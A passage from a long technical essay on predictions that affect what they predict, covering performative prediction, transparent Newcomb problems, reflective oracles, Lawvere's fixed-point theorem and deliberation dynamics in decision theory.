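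r(q) = ½ψ + (1 − ψ)p, where ψ = 4(q − ½)².

With p = 0.9, publishing 90% reduces the favourite's chance to about 64%. The forecast that comes true is about 78%.

### Objections to the continuity assumption

Scriven replied to Simon that an electorate's response to a forecast may well jump at 50%, because the predicted winner changes there and some voters may care only about who is going to win. Suppose that a candidate would get 55% of the vote, but that 8% of the electorate would desert the candidate if the forecast predicted a win. The candidate then gets 47% after any forecast above 50%, and 55% after any other forecast. No forecast is correct. A forecast barely above 50% comes closest, but it is off by about three points and predicts the wrong winner. If only 3% would desert, which is less than the candidate's margin over 50%, a forecast of 52% comes true.

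Votes are also whole numbers, so no election result varies continuously. By itself, this matters little. If raising the forecast by one vote never changes the result by more than j votes, then a forecast that rises from too low to too high must at some point be within (j + 1)/2 votes of the result. With j = 1, some forecast is off by at most one vote. But when j is large, as it is for the deserters, even the best forecast may be far off.

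A crowd can respond almost smoothly even if each member's response jumps, because the jumps happen at different points and average out. But if a single agent never randomises, r(q) is always 0 or 1, so r is continuous only if it is constant. Any deterministic agent that reacts to announced probabilities therefore has a jump somewhere in its response, although not every jump removes the fixed point. Simon's assumption is reasonable for many electorates, but in a predictor game it implies that the agent either ignores the prediction or is willing to randomise.

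The theorem also doesn't identify the correct forecast. Palacio-Vera (2023) notes in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that a forecaster in Grunberg and Modigliani's model has to know every equation of the market and how far the suppliers will believe the forecast. If only half of the farmers believe the published wheat price and the rest still expect $10, the correct forecast is $7.60 instead of $8. Scriven adds that Simon's forecaster succeeds by knowing how the voters would have voted without the forecast and how they respond to it, which the voters themselves don't know. A voter rich enough to repeat the poll could work out the forecast and make it wrong, if only by one vote.

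Later economic theory didn't settle how often a correct forecast exists. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a general model of exchange under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still argued that in most cases where a prediction defeats itself, at least one other prediction would be correct. The two claims are compatible because Grunberg's claim is only about most cases, which leaves room for the exceptions Jordan found to be possible.

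### Performative prediction

Machine-learning researchers study forecasts that change what they forecast under the name "performative prediction". A forecasting model is stable if it does at least as well as any other model on the data that its own use produces. It is optimal if no model has a lower loss when each is judged on the data that its own use would produce. This distinction closely resembles the one between ratifiable policies and policies with the highest ex ante expected utility. *Performative Prediction* (2020), which gave the field its name, proves that a stable model exists under conditions that again include continuity. The proof uses Kakutani's theorem, which extends Brouwer's theorem to functions that return sets of points.

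If the outcome does not depend continuously on the forecast, there may be no forecast that matches the outcome it produces. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) discuss an outcome that is 0 if the forecast is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. A forecaster who always publishes the latest outcome alternates between 0 and 1 forever. The paper also gives a real example of a jump. Schools often offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff, and in Wisconsin the likelihood of graduating jumped at that cutoff.

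Farina and Perdomo restore stability by letting the forecaster choose at random among several models. Suppose the forecaster starts with 0 and then always publishes the average of all past outcomes. The forecasts are 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2, 4/7 and so on. They approach 1/2, while the outcomes keep alternating between 1 and 0. A random draw from a long run of these forecasts is close to stable, since the outcomes average 1/2 and no single forecast would have had a noticeably smaller squared error. Their theorem holds for every response, including those with jumps.

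Forecasts that succeed in this way can still be uninformative. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that randomised forecasts can be calibrated however outcomes respond to them, meaning roughly that events happen as often as the forecasts imply. It also proves that calibrated forecasts may explain none of the variation in outcomes. For example, each forecast of the contrarian outcome is eventually off by about one half, as it would be if the forecaster knew only the long-run average. These forecasts also count as calibrated only when nearby forecasts are grouped together, because a forecast of exactly 1/2 always precedes a 1 and a forecast slightly above 1/2 always precedes a 0.

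Nor does a forecaster who is paid for accuracy always publish the fixed point. A proper scoring rule is a payment scheme under which honest probabilities maximise the forecaster's expected payment, as long as the forecast doesn't affect the event. A penalty equal to the squared error is an example. Suppose that an event would happen with probability 0.6, and that publishing q moves the probability halfway towards q, so that r(q) = 0.3 + 0.5q. The only correct forecast is 0.6, and its expected penalty is 0.24. In general, the expected penalty is

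r(q)(1 − q)² + (1 − r(q))q² = 0.3 − 0.1q,

which is lowest at q = 1. The forecaster therefore announces that the event is certain. It happens 80% of the time, and the expected penalty is 0.2. By exaggerating, the forecaster makes the event more predictable, and this gain outweighs the penalty for the exaggeration. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows that this isn't a freak case. Under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost surely not a fixed point.

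### Repairing the transparent problem

Christopher Meacham dealt with the contrarian by stipulating that agents may not follow such a policy. The ban is hard to justify, because a person standing in front of the boxes could act that way. It also has to cover policies that are only mostly contrarian. A predictor can be right only 10% of the time about an agent that takes one box 10% of the time when the large box is full and 90% of the time when it is empty.

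A better repair is to have the predictor predict only what the agent would do on seeing a full box. In Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real*, the predictor does this and fills the box if and only if it predicts one-boxing. MacDermott and colleagues adopt this version. The predictor can now be right about every policy, since what the agent does on seeing an empty box doesn't affect the prediction. Let p be the probability that the agent takes one box when the large box is full, and s the probability that it does so when the large box is empty. A predictor that foresees the act fills the box with probability F(p, s) = p, which is continuous and doesn't depend on s.

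The four policies have the following expected payoffs against a perfect predictor and against one that is right 99% of the time.

| On seeing a full box | On seeing an empty box | Perfect predictor | 99% predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | $1,000,000 | $990,000 |
| One box | Two boxes | $1,000,000 | $990,010 |
| Two boxes | One box | $0 | $10,010 |
| Two boxes | Two boxes | $1,000 | $11,000 |

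CDT and EDT both recommend taking both boxes whatever the agent sees, because the contents are already visible. An agent that follows either theory therefore has an expected payoff of $11,000. MacDermott and colleagues observe that such an agent would gladly commit in advance to taking one box if it sees the million, which would raise its expected payoff to $990,010.

The contrarian does worst here, because it finds an empty box and takes only that. It no longer proves the predictor wrong, since the prediction was about what it would do if it saw a full box. The repair also makes the predictor's record harder to check, because an observer can compare the prediction with the act directly only when the box is full.

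It also matters which observation the predictor considers. If it filled the box for agents who would take one box on seeing it *empty*, the game would be equally well defined, but the contrarian would earn the most. A perfect predictor would fill the box, and the contrarian would then take both boxes for $1,001,000. Always one-boxing would earn $1,000,000, and the other two policies would earn $1,000 each.

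MacDermott and colleagues derive Drescher's repair from the general principle that an accurate prediction should depend on the agent's decision rule and not on its decision. The original version is circular because the agent sees the prediction, so its decision depends on the prediction, which in turn depends on the decision. A decision rule doesn't depend on what the agent sees, so the prediction can depend on the rule in any way, and the decision can then follow from the rule and the prediction together. However, an "accurate" prediction then no longer has to match the act. A predictor that reads the contrarian's rule perfectly still has to do something with the box, and the agent's act will look like a refutation whatever the predictor does.

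Keeping the prediction hidden also removes the difficulty, as in the ordinary Newcomb problem. An agent that can't see the prediction can't base its response on it, so r is constant and has exactly one fixed point. But the agent may still infer the prediction. In one of Scriven's examples, an insurer turns down a driver with a bad record without explaining why. The driver realizes that the insurer expects another accident, drives more carefully and proves the insurer wrong.

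Scriven goes further and argues that an agent can contradict even a secret prediction if it can work out what the prediction is. Suppose that the agent knows everything the predictor knows about it, can calculate whatever follows from that information before choosing, and cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about any other difference between its options. If the information implies that the agent will perform a certain act, the agent will work this out and do something else, so the implication will be false. The predictor's information about such an agent therefore either contains an error or yields no prediction.

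The conclusion follows from the assumptions, but the assumptions are strong, because the agent must finish the predictor's calculation before it acts. If the predictor works by simulating the agent, that calculation includes the agent's attempt to finish it. An agent that can't finish in time can still choose uniformly at random among its n options, which gives the predictor a 1/n chance of being right.

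### When several predictions would come true

An agent that takes one box on seeing the million and two boxes otherwise has the best policy under Drescher's rules. Under the original rules, its payoff is undetermined, because the predictor would be right whether it filled the box or left it empty. A predictor that would rather keep its money can predict two-boxing every time, pay out $1,000 and never be wrong. The agent's policy determines which predictions would come true, but the predictor chooses among them, so no dependence function F exists for this policy without a rule for that choice.

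Palacio-Vera describes the same thing on a larger scale. He calls people "trackers" if they do what they expect others to do, like bank depositors who have heard a rumour and want to withdraw only if the others will. "Hermits" do the opposite, like drivers who choose between two routes and want the emptier road. In his model, a group with enough hermits usually settles at one outcome, and the forecaster's task is to find it. A group made up entirely of trackers has a range of possible outcomes, and a forecast of any of them comes true if everyone believes it, whether it says that most depositors will stay or that most will leave.

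A forecaster in that position can be perfectly accurate and still decide what happens, so a good record is no evidence that the forecaster is merely describing events. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call predicting well by influencing the outcome "steering", as opposed to learning. A forecaster can also steer with a false forecast. In one of Palacio-Vera's examples, a forecaster knows that the outcome will be half of whatever the forecast says, so by announcing 7/8 the forecaster knowingly brings about 7/16.

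The agent can take this choice away from the predictor. If it takes one box whatever it sees, only a prediction of one-boxing can come true, so a predictor that is never wrong has to fill the box. The agent must be disposed to leave $1,000 behind if it sees an empty box. Whether that disposition is rational is open to dispute, but against a perfect predictor it costs the agent nothing, because the agent never sees the empty box.

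## Agents that predict each other

A predictor that can choose among several correct predictions has some of the freedom of a player. In other games, both sides are players, and each responds to a prediction of the other. *The Ubiquitous Converse Lawvere Problem* (Garrabrant, 2017) describes two such agents in a prisoner's dilemma, where each can cooperate or defect. FairBot treats its opponent as the opponent treats it, and UnfairBot does the opposite.

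FairBot does what it predicts its opponent will do, and UnfairBot does the opposite. If both are deterministic and predict correctly, no pair of acts is consistent with these rules. If UnfairBot cooperates, FairBot cooperates too, so UnfairBot should have defected. If UnfairBot defects, so does FairBot, and UnfairBot should have cooperated. The contradiction disappears if the agents can randomize and each responds to the other's probability of cooperating. Let FairBot cooperate with probability x and UnfairBot with probability y. Then x = y and y = 1 − x, so both are 1/2.

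Any two continuous response rules have at least one solution of this kind. Together they map each point (x, y) of a square to a point of the same square, so Brouwer's theorem applies. But players who want to win often use discontinuous rules. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins it if they differ. The first player should play heads if the probability that the second plays heads is above 1/2, and tails if it is below 1/2. The second player should do the reverse. These rules are versions of FairBot and UnfairBot that jump at 1/2.

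*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) considers two programs that play this game and can read each other's source code. If each runs the other to predict it, neither ever finishes. A halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any ordinary program will stop, doesn't solve the problem. It makes ordinary programs predictable, but both players now use the oracle, and it can't in general predict programs that use it.

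### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein and colleagues therefore define a different imaginary device, the reflective oracle. A query to it consists of a program M and a threshold p. The program may flip coins and may consult the same oracle. If M is sure to halt and output 0 or 1, the oracle follows three rules:

- If M outputs 1 with a probability above p, the oracle answers 1.
- If M outputs 1 with a probability below p, the oracle answers 0.
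- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any probabilities.

Repeated queries get independent answers, even when they are identical.

A program can ask the oracle whether it will output 1 with probability above 1/2, and then output the opposite of the answer. Let z be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so that the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − z. If 1 − z were above 1/2, the oracle would always answer 1, and the program would never output 1. If 1 − z were below 1/2, the oracle would always answer 0, and the program would always output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so z must be 1/2. The third rule allows the oracle to answer at random here because the program's probability of outputting 1 exactly equals the threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, the same reasoning gives z = 0.7, and the program outputs 1 with probability 0.3.

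By contrast, if a program outputs whatever the oracle answers and the threshold is 1/2, the oracle is correct whether it always answers 1, always answers 0 or tosses a fair coin. There are therefore many reflective oracles, and they give different answers about such programs.

### Why such an oracle exists

The existence proof uses an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem, which applies to functions that return sets. Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply because it requires a continuous function, and the oracle's answer jumps at the threshold. Suppose K is a compact convex set and F assigns to each point of K a non-empty convex subset of K. Suppose also that F has a closed graph, meaning that if points xₙ converge to x, points yₙ converge to y, and each yₙ is in F(xₙ), then y is in F(x). Kakutani's theorem guarantees that some point x is in its own set F(x).

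For example, the graph of the contrarian response rule jumps past the diagonal at the announcement 1/2. If we let the rule return the whole interval from 0 to 1 there, the graph gains a vertical segment. That segment crosses the diagonal at 1/2, which is the fixed point.

Fallenstein and colleagues apply this idea to every program at once. A candidate oracle comes with two lists of numbers between 0 and 1. The first gives, for each query (M, p), the probability query(M, p) that the oracle answers 1. The second gives, for each program M, a value eval(M), intended as the probability that M outputs 1. The map F takes a pair of lists and returns every pair that meets the following conditions.

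The new query(M, p) must be 1 if eval(M) is above p and 0 if it is below p, and it can be anything from 0 to 1 if they are equal. The new eval(M) comes from running M for one step. If M tosses a fair coin, for instance, the new value is the average of the old values for the two states M could be in afterwards. If M consults the oracle, the average is weighted by the old query probabilities. If M halts, the value is its output.

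Pairs of lists form a compact convex set, and the sets that F returns are convex. The graph of F is closed because F allows both 0 and 1 as answers when eval(M) equals the threshold p. As eval(M) approaches p from above, the required answer stays 1, and as it approaches from below, the required answer stays 0, so the limiting answer is allowed at p in either case. Kakutani's theorem therefore gives a fixed point of F, meaning a pair of lists that belongs to the set F returns for it. For programs that halt, the first list in this pair obeys the three rules.

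The proof also covers programs that may run forever. For these, eval(M) lies between the probability that M outputs 1 and the probability that it doesn't output 0. The oracle in effect divides the probability of never halting between the two outputs.

### From oracles to equilibria

An agent can use a reflective oracle to follow CDT without simulating anybody. Suppose it has two acts, 0 and 1, whose causal effects have expected utilities u₀ and u₁ on a scale from 0 to 1. Fallenstein and colleagues define a program E that outputs 1 with probability

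½(1 + u₁ − u₀).

E outputs 1 with a probability above 1/2 exactly when act 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2 and performs the act that the oracle names. If act 0 yields $20 and act 1 yields $15, with utilities of 1 and 0.75, E outputs 1 with probability 0.375, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent takes the $20.

Suppose that in Matching Pennies the first player chooses heads (act 1) with probability x and the second player does so with probability y. The first player's E then outputs 1 with probability y, and the second player's E outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. The oracle's rules allow only one solution, in which both players choose heads half the time and all of the randomness comes from the oracle.

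This is the game's Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which each player's policy is a best response to the others'. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents built in this way always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle makes them play it. They also prove a converse, which applies to any finite set of queries about programs that consult the oracle a limited number of times and only with queries from that set. One can find correct answers to these queries by constructing a suitable game and finding one of its equilibria.

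The equilibrium can be poor. In Dai's game, where two copies share $20 if their answers differ, both answering at random is an equilibrium, and some reflective oracles produce it. The copies then earn an average of $10 between them. In a prisoner's dilemma, two copies of the same agent both defect, because each treats the other's probability of defecting as fixed, and defecting then gives it a higher payoff. The oracle solves the problem of predicting an agent who is predicting you, but it does not settle whether an agent should choose an act or a policy.

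### Learning to predict another learner

The original proof gave no method for constructing a reflective oracle. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein later proved that at least one is limit-computable, meaning a program can produce estimates that converge to each of the oracle's probabilities, but it can't compute how close its current estimate is.

That result came from work on an older problem in game theory. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that players who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule learn to predict each other in a repeated game, provided that their initial beliefs give some probability to what the others actually do. This condition, known as a grain of truth, is hard to satisfy because each player's strategy is a best response to its beliefs. A class of strategies therefore has to contain the best responses to beliefs about that same class.

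If players expect each other to use strategies from a small class, their best responses can also belong to that class. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, suppose each player believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown round or until someone defects, whichever comes first, and then defect forever. The best response to such beliefs has the same form. But this class contains very few strategies and suits only one game, and several impossibility theorems suggested that larger classes would not have this property.

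*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) solves the problem with the class of all strategies that a program can carry out with the help of a given reflective oracle. This class contains every computable strategy and the best responses to all reasonable beliefs over the class. In a known repeated game, Bayesian players with such beliefs eventually play approximately a Nash equilibrium. Wyeth and colleagues find this surprising for games like Matching Pennies, because Bayesian players don't have to randomise.

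Their result for unknown games uses Thompson sampling, in which a player draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. They prove that some limit-computable strategies of this sort work in every computable game, in the sense that for any margin ε, the probability that a player's strategy is within ε of a best response converges to 1.

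*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles for agents that reason differently. These agents predict their own acts as well as what they will observe, and treat an act as evidence about what similar agents will do. Two copies in a prisoner's dilemma therefore cooperate, as EDT recommends. The agents don't need to be told that they are similar, because their initial beliefs favour worlds with short descriptions, and a world containing the same program twice has a shorter description than one containing two unrelated programs.

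Meulemans and colleagues prove that these agents converge to what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is approximately the best given its beliefs, including its beliefs about how its acts correlate with those of others. These beliefs could be wrong about acts the agent never tries, so the result doesn't guarantee that agents will discover cooperation when they would gain from it.

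An agent may also face an opponent whose behaviour is only partly predictable. For example, in a sequence of 0s and 1s, the odd entries might be one player's moves and the even entries a copier's replies, each repeating the entry before it. The first player may follow no computable rule. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, asks whether a universal predictor would learn to predict the copier. Solomonoff induction, the standard model of such a predictor, mixes the forecasts of all computable hypotheses and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. Its ordinary form can fail to learn that the copier repeats the previous entry, but a version with normalised probabilities succeeds.

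The ordinary predictor is harder to compute than the hypotheses it mixes, so it doesn't belong to a class of hypotheses that it could itself use to make computable forecasts. Giving it a stronger conventional oracle enlarges the class, and the new predictor again falls outside. With a reflective oracle, the predictor is a member of its own class. Kusum can therefore construct a hypothesis that predicts the copier's replies with certainty and borrows the predictor's own forecasts for everything else. If ξ is the predictor and ν is any hypothesis in the class, then for every finite record s,

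ξ(s) ≥ 2^(−K) ν(s),

where K is the length in bits of the shortest description of ν. Dividing out the forecasts that ξ and ν share leaves only the copier's replies. If K is 100, the probabilities that ξ gives to the correct replies, multiplied together, can never fall below 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The predictor can therefore give the correct reply a probability of 1/2 or less at most 100 times, however long the game lasts and however erratic the other player is.

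### A space of agents with every policy

Reflective oracles work with programs. In 2017 Garrabrant asked whether one could do something similar with continuity alone. Let X be a space of possible agents, and let f_A(B) be the probability that agent A cooperates when it meets agent B. A policy is then a function from X to the interval [0, 1]. The question is whether there is a space X in which a small change in an agent makes only a small change in its policy, and every continuous policy is the policy of some agent. The map from agents to policies would then be a continuous surjection from X to [0, 1]^X, the space of continuous functions from X to [0, 1].

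A diagonal argument may seem to rule this out, as Cantor's argument rules out a list of all infinite sequences of 0s and 1s. William Lawvere found the theorem behind such arguments. nLab's *Lawvere's fixed point theorem* states it for any cartesian closed category, roughly a setting in which the maps between two objects themselves form an object. Applied to agents, it implies that if every policy towards agents, with outputs in some set Y, belongs to some agent, then every function r from Y to itself has a fixed point.

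For the proof, fix r and consider the policy of treating each agent B with r(f_B(B)), the result of applying r to the way B treats itself. By assumption, some agent A has this policy. When A meets itself, f_A(A) = r(f_A(A)), so f_A(A) is a fixed point of r.

If agents can only cooperate or defect, r can swap the two acts. The swap has no fixed point, so no set of deterministic agents covers every policy. If agents instead choose a probability of cooperating and policies must be continuous, the argument produces no contradiction, because every continuous function from [0, 1] to itself has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem. The swap becomes r(q) = 1 − q, and an agent that applies it to itself cooperates half the time. If outputs were points on a circle, no space of agents could cover every continuous policy, since rotating a circle by a quarter turn leaves no point in place.

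If such a space existed, the converse of Lawvere's theorem would hold for the interval, and Lawvere's theorem would prove Brouwer's theorem for the interval. Garrabrant therefore called the question the converse Lawvere problem. But agents and policies can't match perfectly. Sam Eisenstat showed that if each policy belonged to exactly one agent, and similar policies belonged to similar agents, one could choose a fixed point for every continuous function from [0, 1] to itself so that the choice varied continuously with the function. No such choice exists. For example, the functions 0.999q and 0.999q + 0.001 are both very close to r(q) = q, but their only fixed points are 0 and 1, respectively.

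A surjection from agents to policies does not guarantee an agent that matches its opponent. For any fixed agent A, it guarantees an agent A′ that treats everyone as they treat A, but FairBot has to treat everyone as they treat FairBot, so A and A′ would have to be the same agent. Garrabrant therefore calls a continuous map f from X to [0, 1]^X ubiquitous if every continuous map g between the same spaces agrees with it for at least one agent. Let g assign to each agent B the policy of treating others as they treat B. If f is ubiquitous, then f and g assign the same policy to some agent, and that agent is FairBot. The same argument shows that UnfairBot exists.

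Garrabrant scores each agent by twice the probability that its opponent cooperates, minus the probability that it cooperates itself. Against FairBot these probabilities are equal, so an opponent that cooperates with probability p scores 2p − p = p. Its best policy is to always cooperate, which scores 1. A causal decision theorist treats FairBot's probability of cooperating as fixed, so it defects because cooperating would lower its score. FairBot then defects as well, and the causal decision theorist scores 0.

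### Attempts at an answer

David Simmons ruled out many of the obvious candidates for X. For example, he proved that no metric space, where any two agents are some distance apart, has a uniformly continuous f that covers every uniformly continuous policy. Uniform continuity, which replaces continuity in this theorem, means that a given precision in a function's output requires the same precision in its input everywhere. This is a natural requirement for an agent that must compute its response with a fixed amount of effort, whoever it meets.

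The proof works by constructing a policy that is more sensitive than any agent's. Suppose that moving an opponent by a distance d never changes any agent's response by more than 10d, and that some agent has others arbitrarily close to it. Take the policy of cooperating with probability √d towards an agent at distance d from that one (and with probability 1 when d is above 1). Between d = 0 and d = 0.0001, this probability rises by 0.01, while no agent's response changes by more than 0.001. So no agent has this policy, even though it is uniformly continuous. If instead there is a minimum distance between agents, every policy is uniformly continuous, and Cantor's argument applies.

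Simmons also proved that X can't be a locally compact Polish space, even with ordinary continuity. A Polish space has a countable set of points that can approximate every point in the space, and a metric with no missing limits. It is locally compact if every point has a compact neighbourhood. Ordinary n-dimensional space meets both conditions, so letting n numbers range freely can't produce a suitable space of agents.

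McCallum (2020), in *Brouwer fixed point theorem as a corollary of Lawvere*, offers a proof that no topological space X will do, provided that [0, 1]^X has a suitable topology. The proof fails as written. It uses a collection of real numbers that contains everything computable from its members, and it needs a continuous function r on [0, 1] that is described within the collection but has no fixed point in it. Such functions exist on a square but not on an interval. If we repeatedly halve the interval and keep a half in which r(q) − q changes sign, either some midpoint is a fixed point or the halving computes one, so the collection always contains a fixed point.

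McCallum also argues for a positive variant that puts two topologies on the same set of agents, a finer one when they act and a coarser one when others observe them. Two agents could then be very close in the coarser topology and still have very different policies, which the original question was meant to exclude. This argument can't be right as it stands either. It requires the space of outputs to be contractible, meaning that it can be shrunk continuously to a point, but McCallum remarks that the proof makes no essential use of this. Without that condition, the proof would apply to a circle and wrongly give every rotation a fixed point. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2025) describes the scope of McCallum's proposal without reproducing its proofs. This work therefore leaves the question for general topological spaces unsettled.

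A positive answer is possible in a different kind of mathematics. *The Countable Reals* (Bauer and Hanson, 2024) constructs a topos, a mathematical universe with its own logic, in which the natural numbers map onto all functions from the natural numbers to [0, 1]. If each number stands for an agent, every policy towards agents is the policy of some agent, and Brouwer's theorem follows from Lawvere's. The law of excluded middle and the axiom of countable choice both fail in this topos. The construction starts from a sequence of real numbers, discovered by Joseph Miller, that already contains every number between 0 and 1 that a program can compute from it without relying on how the sequence is written down. A diagonal argument therefore cannot compute a missing number in this way.

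Reflective oracles answer the question in spirit without changing the logic. The agents are programs with access to the same reflective oracle, and a policy is any function from programs to probabilities that such a program can compute. Some programs never halt against some opponents, so they have no complete policy. Without an oracle, no computable procedure can extend all their partial policies to complete ones, because a diagonal argument would apply to the resulting list.

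The repair is possible because the oracle already assigns a definite probability to each output of every program. A program can reproduce that probability by repeated halving. It queries the oracle on whether the probability is above 1/2, then tosses a fair coin. On heads it outputs the oracle's answer, and on tails it repeats the process with the midpoint of the remaining interval. If the probability is 0.7, for example, the program outputs 1 at the first step with probability 0.5 and at a later step with probability 0.2. The procedure halts with probability 1 and does not change the output probabilities of programs that always halted. Every allowed policy therefore belongs to some agent.

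The stronger, ubiquitous version holds too, because a program can refer to its own source code. FairBot can use the oracle to find the probability that its opponent cooperates with it, and then cooperate with the same probability. The oracle's existence follows from Kakutani's theorem, which generalises Brouwer's, so this isn't a new proof of Brouwer's theorem. When FairBot plays a copy of itself, any probability of cooperating would match, so the two copies may always cooperate or always defect, depending on the oracle.

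## Deliberation and learning that settle or cycle

An agent can also respond to a prediction of itself. While it deliberates, it has some expectation about what it will do, and in a predictor game that expectation is evidence of what the predictor has done. (Some philosophers deny that a deliberating agent can have credences about its own act.)

In Death in Damascus, Death goes to the city where he expects the man to be. Let q be the man's credence, midway through deliberating, that he will stay in Damascus. He trusts Death's foresight, so q is also his credence that Death is there. If survival is worth 10 and death 0, staying has a causal expected utility of 10(1 − q) and fleeing to Aleppo has 10q. The more confident he is that he will go to a city, the worse it looks. At q = 0.4, staying is worth 6 and fleeing 4. If that makes him certain that he will stay, staying is then worth 0 and fleeing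 10. If he then becomes certain that he will flee, the values swap again, so a man who always switches to whichever city looks better never finishes deliberating.

In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) considers this instability a real problem for CDT because he thinks a rational person shouldn't be able to foresee regretting a decision. The paper's main example, which comes from Andy Egan, is less symmetrical. Johnny can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Pressing is worth 10 to him if he isn't a psychopath and −100 if he is, and not pressing is worth 0. His initial credence that he is a psychopath is 0.01, so the expected value of pressing is 8.9. But his credence that he is a psychopath *given that he presses* is 0.9, so once he is sure that he will press, the expected value of pressing falls to −89. If he then becomes sure that he won't press, he concludes that he isn't a psychopath,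 and the expected value of pressing rises to 10.

### Changing one's mind gradually

The philosopher Brian Skyrms modelled deliberation as a gradual process. The agent's state of indecision is a set of probabilities, one for each act. The value of this state, the "status quo", is the average of the acts' expected utilities, weighted by those probabilities. At each step the agent shifts some probability towards acts that are better than the status quo, then recalculates.

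Pacuit, in *Models of Strategic Reasoning*, gives the two conditions under which a rule for doing this "seeks the good". It must raise the probability of an act only if that act is better than the status quo, and it must raise the total probability of all such acts whenever there are any. One rule that qualifies is the Nash dynamics, which an online simulator, *Deliberation Dynamics*, lets users run. The covetability of an act A in a state P is the amount by which A beats the status quo, or zero if it doesn't:

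cov(A) = max(EU(A) − EU(P), 0).

The new probability of A is then

p′(A) = (p(A) + cov(A)) / (1 + Σ cov(B)),

where the sum covers all the acts.

Suppose we score survival as 1 instead of 10, and the man starts at q = 0.4. Staying is worth 0.6, fleeing 0.4 and the status quo 0.48. The covetability of staying is 0.12, so q rises to 0.52/1.12, or about 0.464. The next values are 0.484 and 0.492, and q approaches 1/2.

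If survival scores 10, the same rule produces 0.4, 0.73, 0.17, 0.87, 0.12, and the man's credence eventually alternates between about 0.11 and 0.89. A change of units should make no difference to a decision, but here it makes every step larger. Dividing each covetability by 10 would make the steps small again. Deliberation therefore settles only if credences move slowly enough as well as in the right direction.

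A resting point exists whatever the size of the steps. The man's best reply jumps from one city to the other at q = 1/2, but covetability rises smoothly from zero on either side of that point. The Nash dynamics is therefore a continuous function from the set of states of indecision to itself, so it has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem. Arntzenius makes the same argument for any continuous rule, if the agent has finitely many acts and distinguishes finitely many situations.

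Pacuit adds that all rules that seek the good have the same fixed points, the states in which no act is better than the status quo. The value of the status quo is the average of the acts' values, weighted by their probabilities, so at a fixed point every act with a positive probability must be equally good. If we read those probabilities as a policy, this is the test for ratifiability (for an agent sure that it isn't a simulation). In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is $1,000 better in every state, so such deliberation can settle only on certainty of two-boxing. Moving gradually stops the cycling but doesn't bring the agent closer to the policy with the highest ex ante expected utility.

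Johnny comes to rest when pressing is worth exactly 0. This requires a credence of 1/11 that he is a psychopath, and therefore a credence of 10/99, about 0.10, that he will press. (Arntzenius gives 9/110 and 10/110, but pressing would still be worth 1 there.)

The existence proof fails if the predictor's response changes discontinuously with the agent's final credences. Arntzenius gives the example of a predictor who pays only people who end their deliberation undecided. He sets such predictors aside because the laws of our world are plausibly continuous, so no physical system could respond that way.

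### Acting from a state of indecision

At his resting point, the man in Damascus gives each city a probability of 1/2, but he still has to go somewhere. Arntzenius tentatively holds that a mixed decision is the set of credences a rational deliberation ends with, not a decision to let chance pick the act. People rarely have a chance device whose odds they can set, and anyone who had one would face a different problem, with a new act for every setting. Arntzenius admits it is odd that, on this view, decision theory evaluates credences about acts but doesn't identify which act is rational.

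James Joyce defended a more permissive position in a 2012 paper on regret and instability. He argued that an agent should deliberate until its beliefs reflect all the evidence that deliberating provides, including evidence about its own inclinations. The remaining acts are then equally good, and the agent may pick any of them. It may regret the choice a moment later, but only because of evidence it didn't have when it chose. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, tentatively sides with Joyce and argues that the mixed-decision proposal of Arntzenius and Wallace relies on an incorrect way of calculating expected utilities in many of these cases.

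Both views leave the act to something other than deliberation. The blog post *Dicing with death* accepts this and concludes that some non-deliberative mechanism must break the tie. It responds to a case by Arif Ahmed in which the man can pay a small fee to let a coin choose his city, and Death can't predict the coin. Suppose the fee is 1, so that using the coin is worth 4. An undecided man thinks either city is worth 5, so he refuses the coin. This is sensible if Death can't foresee how the tie will break, because the man can then be as unpredictable as the coin for free. If Death can foresee it, the man gets 0 by refusing. His credences are the same in both cases, so the resting point alone doesn't determine how well he can expect to do.

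In some problems, deliberation can settle at more than one point. In a coordination game that Bell and colleagues use, an agent meets an opponent who draws an act from the same policy. Both get 2 if both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b*, and nothing if they differ. If the probability of *a* is p, then *a* is worth 2p and *b* is worth 1 − p, so deliberation can settle at p = 1, p = 0 or p = 1/3. An agent that starts below 1/3 and adjusts p in small steps ends up at *b*, where it gets 1 instead of the 2 it would get at *a*. Arntzenius therefore also requires an ideally rational agent to be in an equilibrium that no other equilibrium is better than. This selects *a*, but only by comparing whole states of indecision, which is a limited form of policy selection.

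### The Adversarial Offer

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case in which a causal decision theorist willingly pays for a bad bet. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not take. Both believe her predictions are right 75% of the time.

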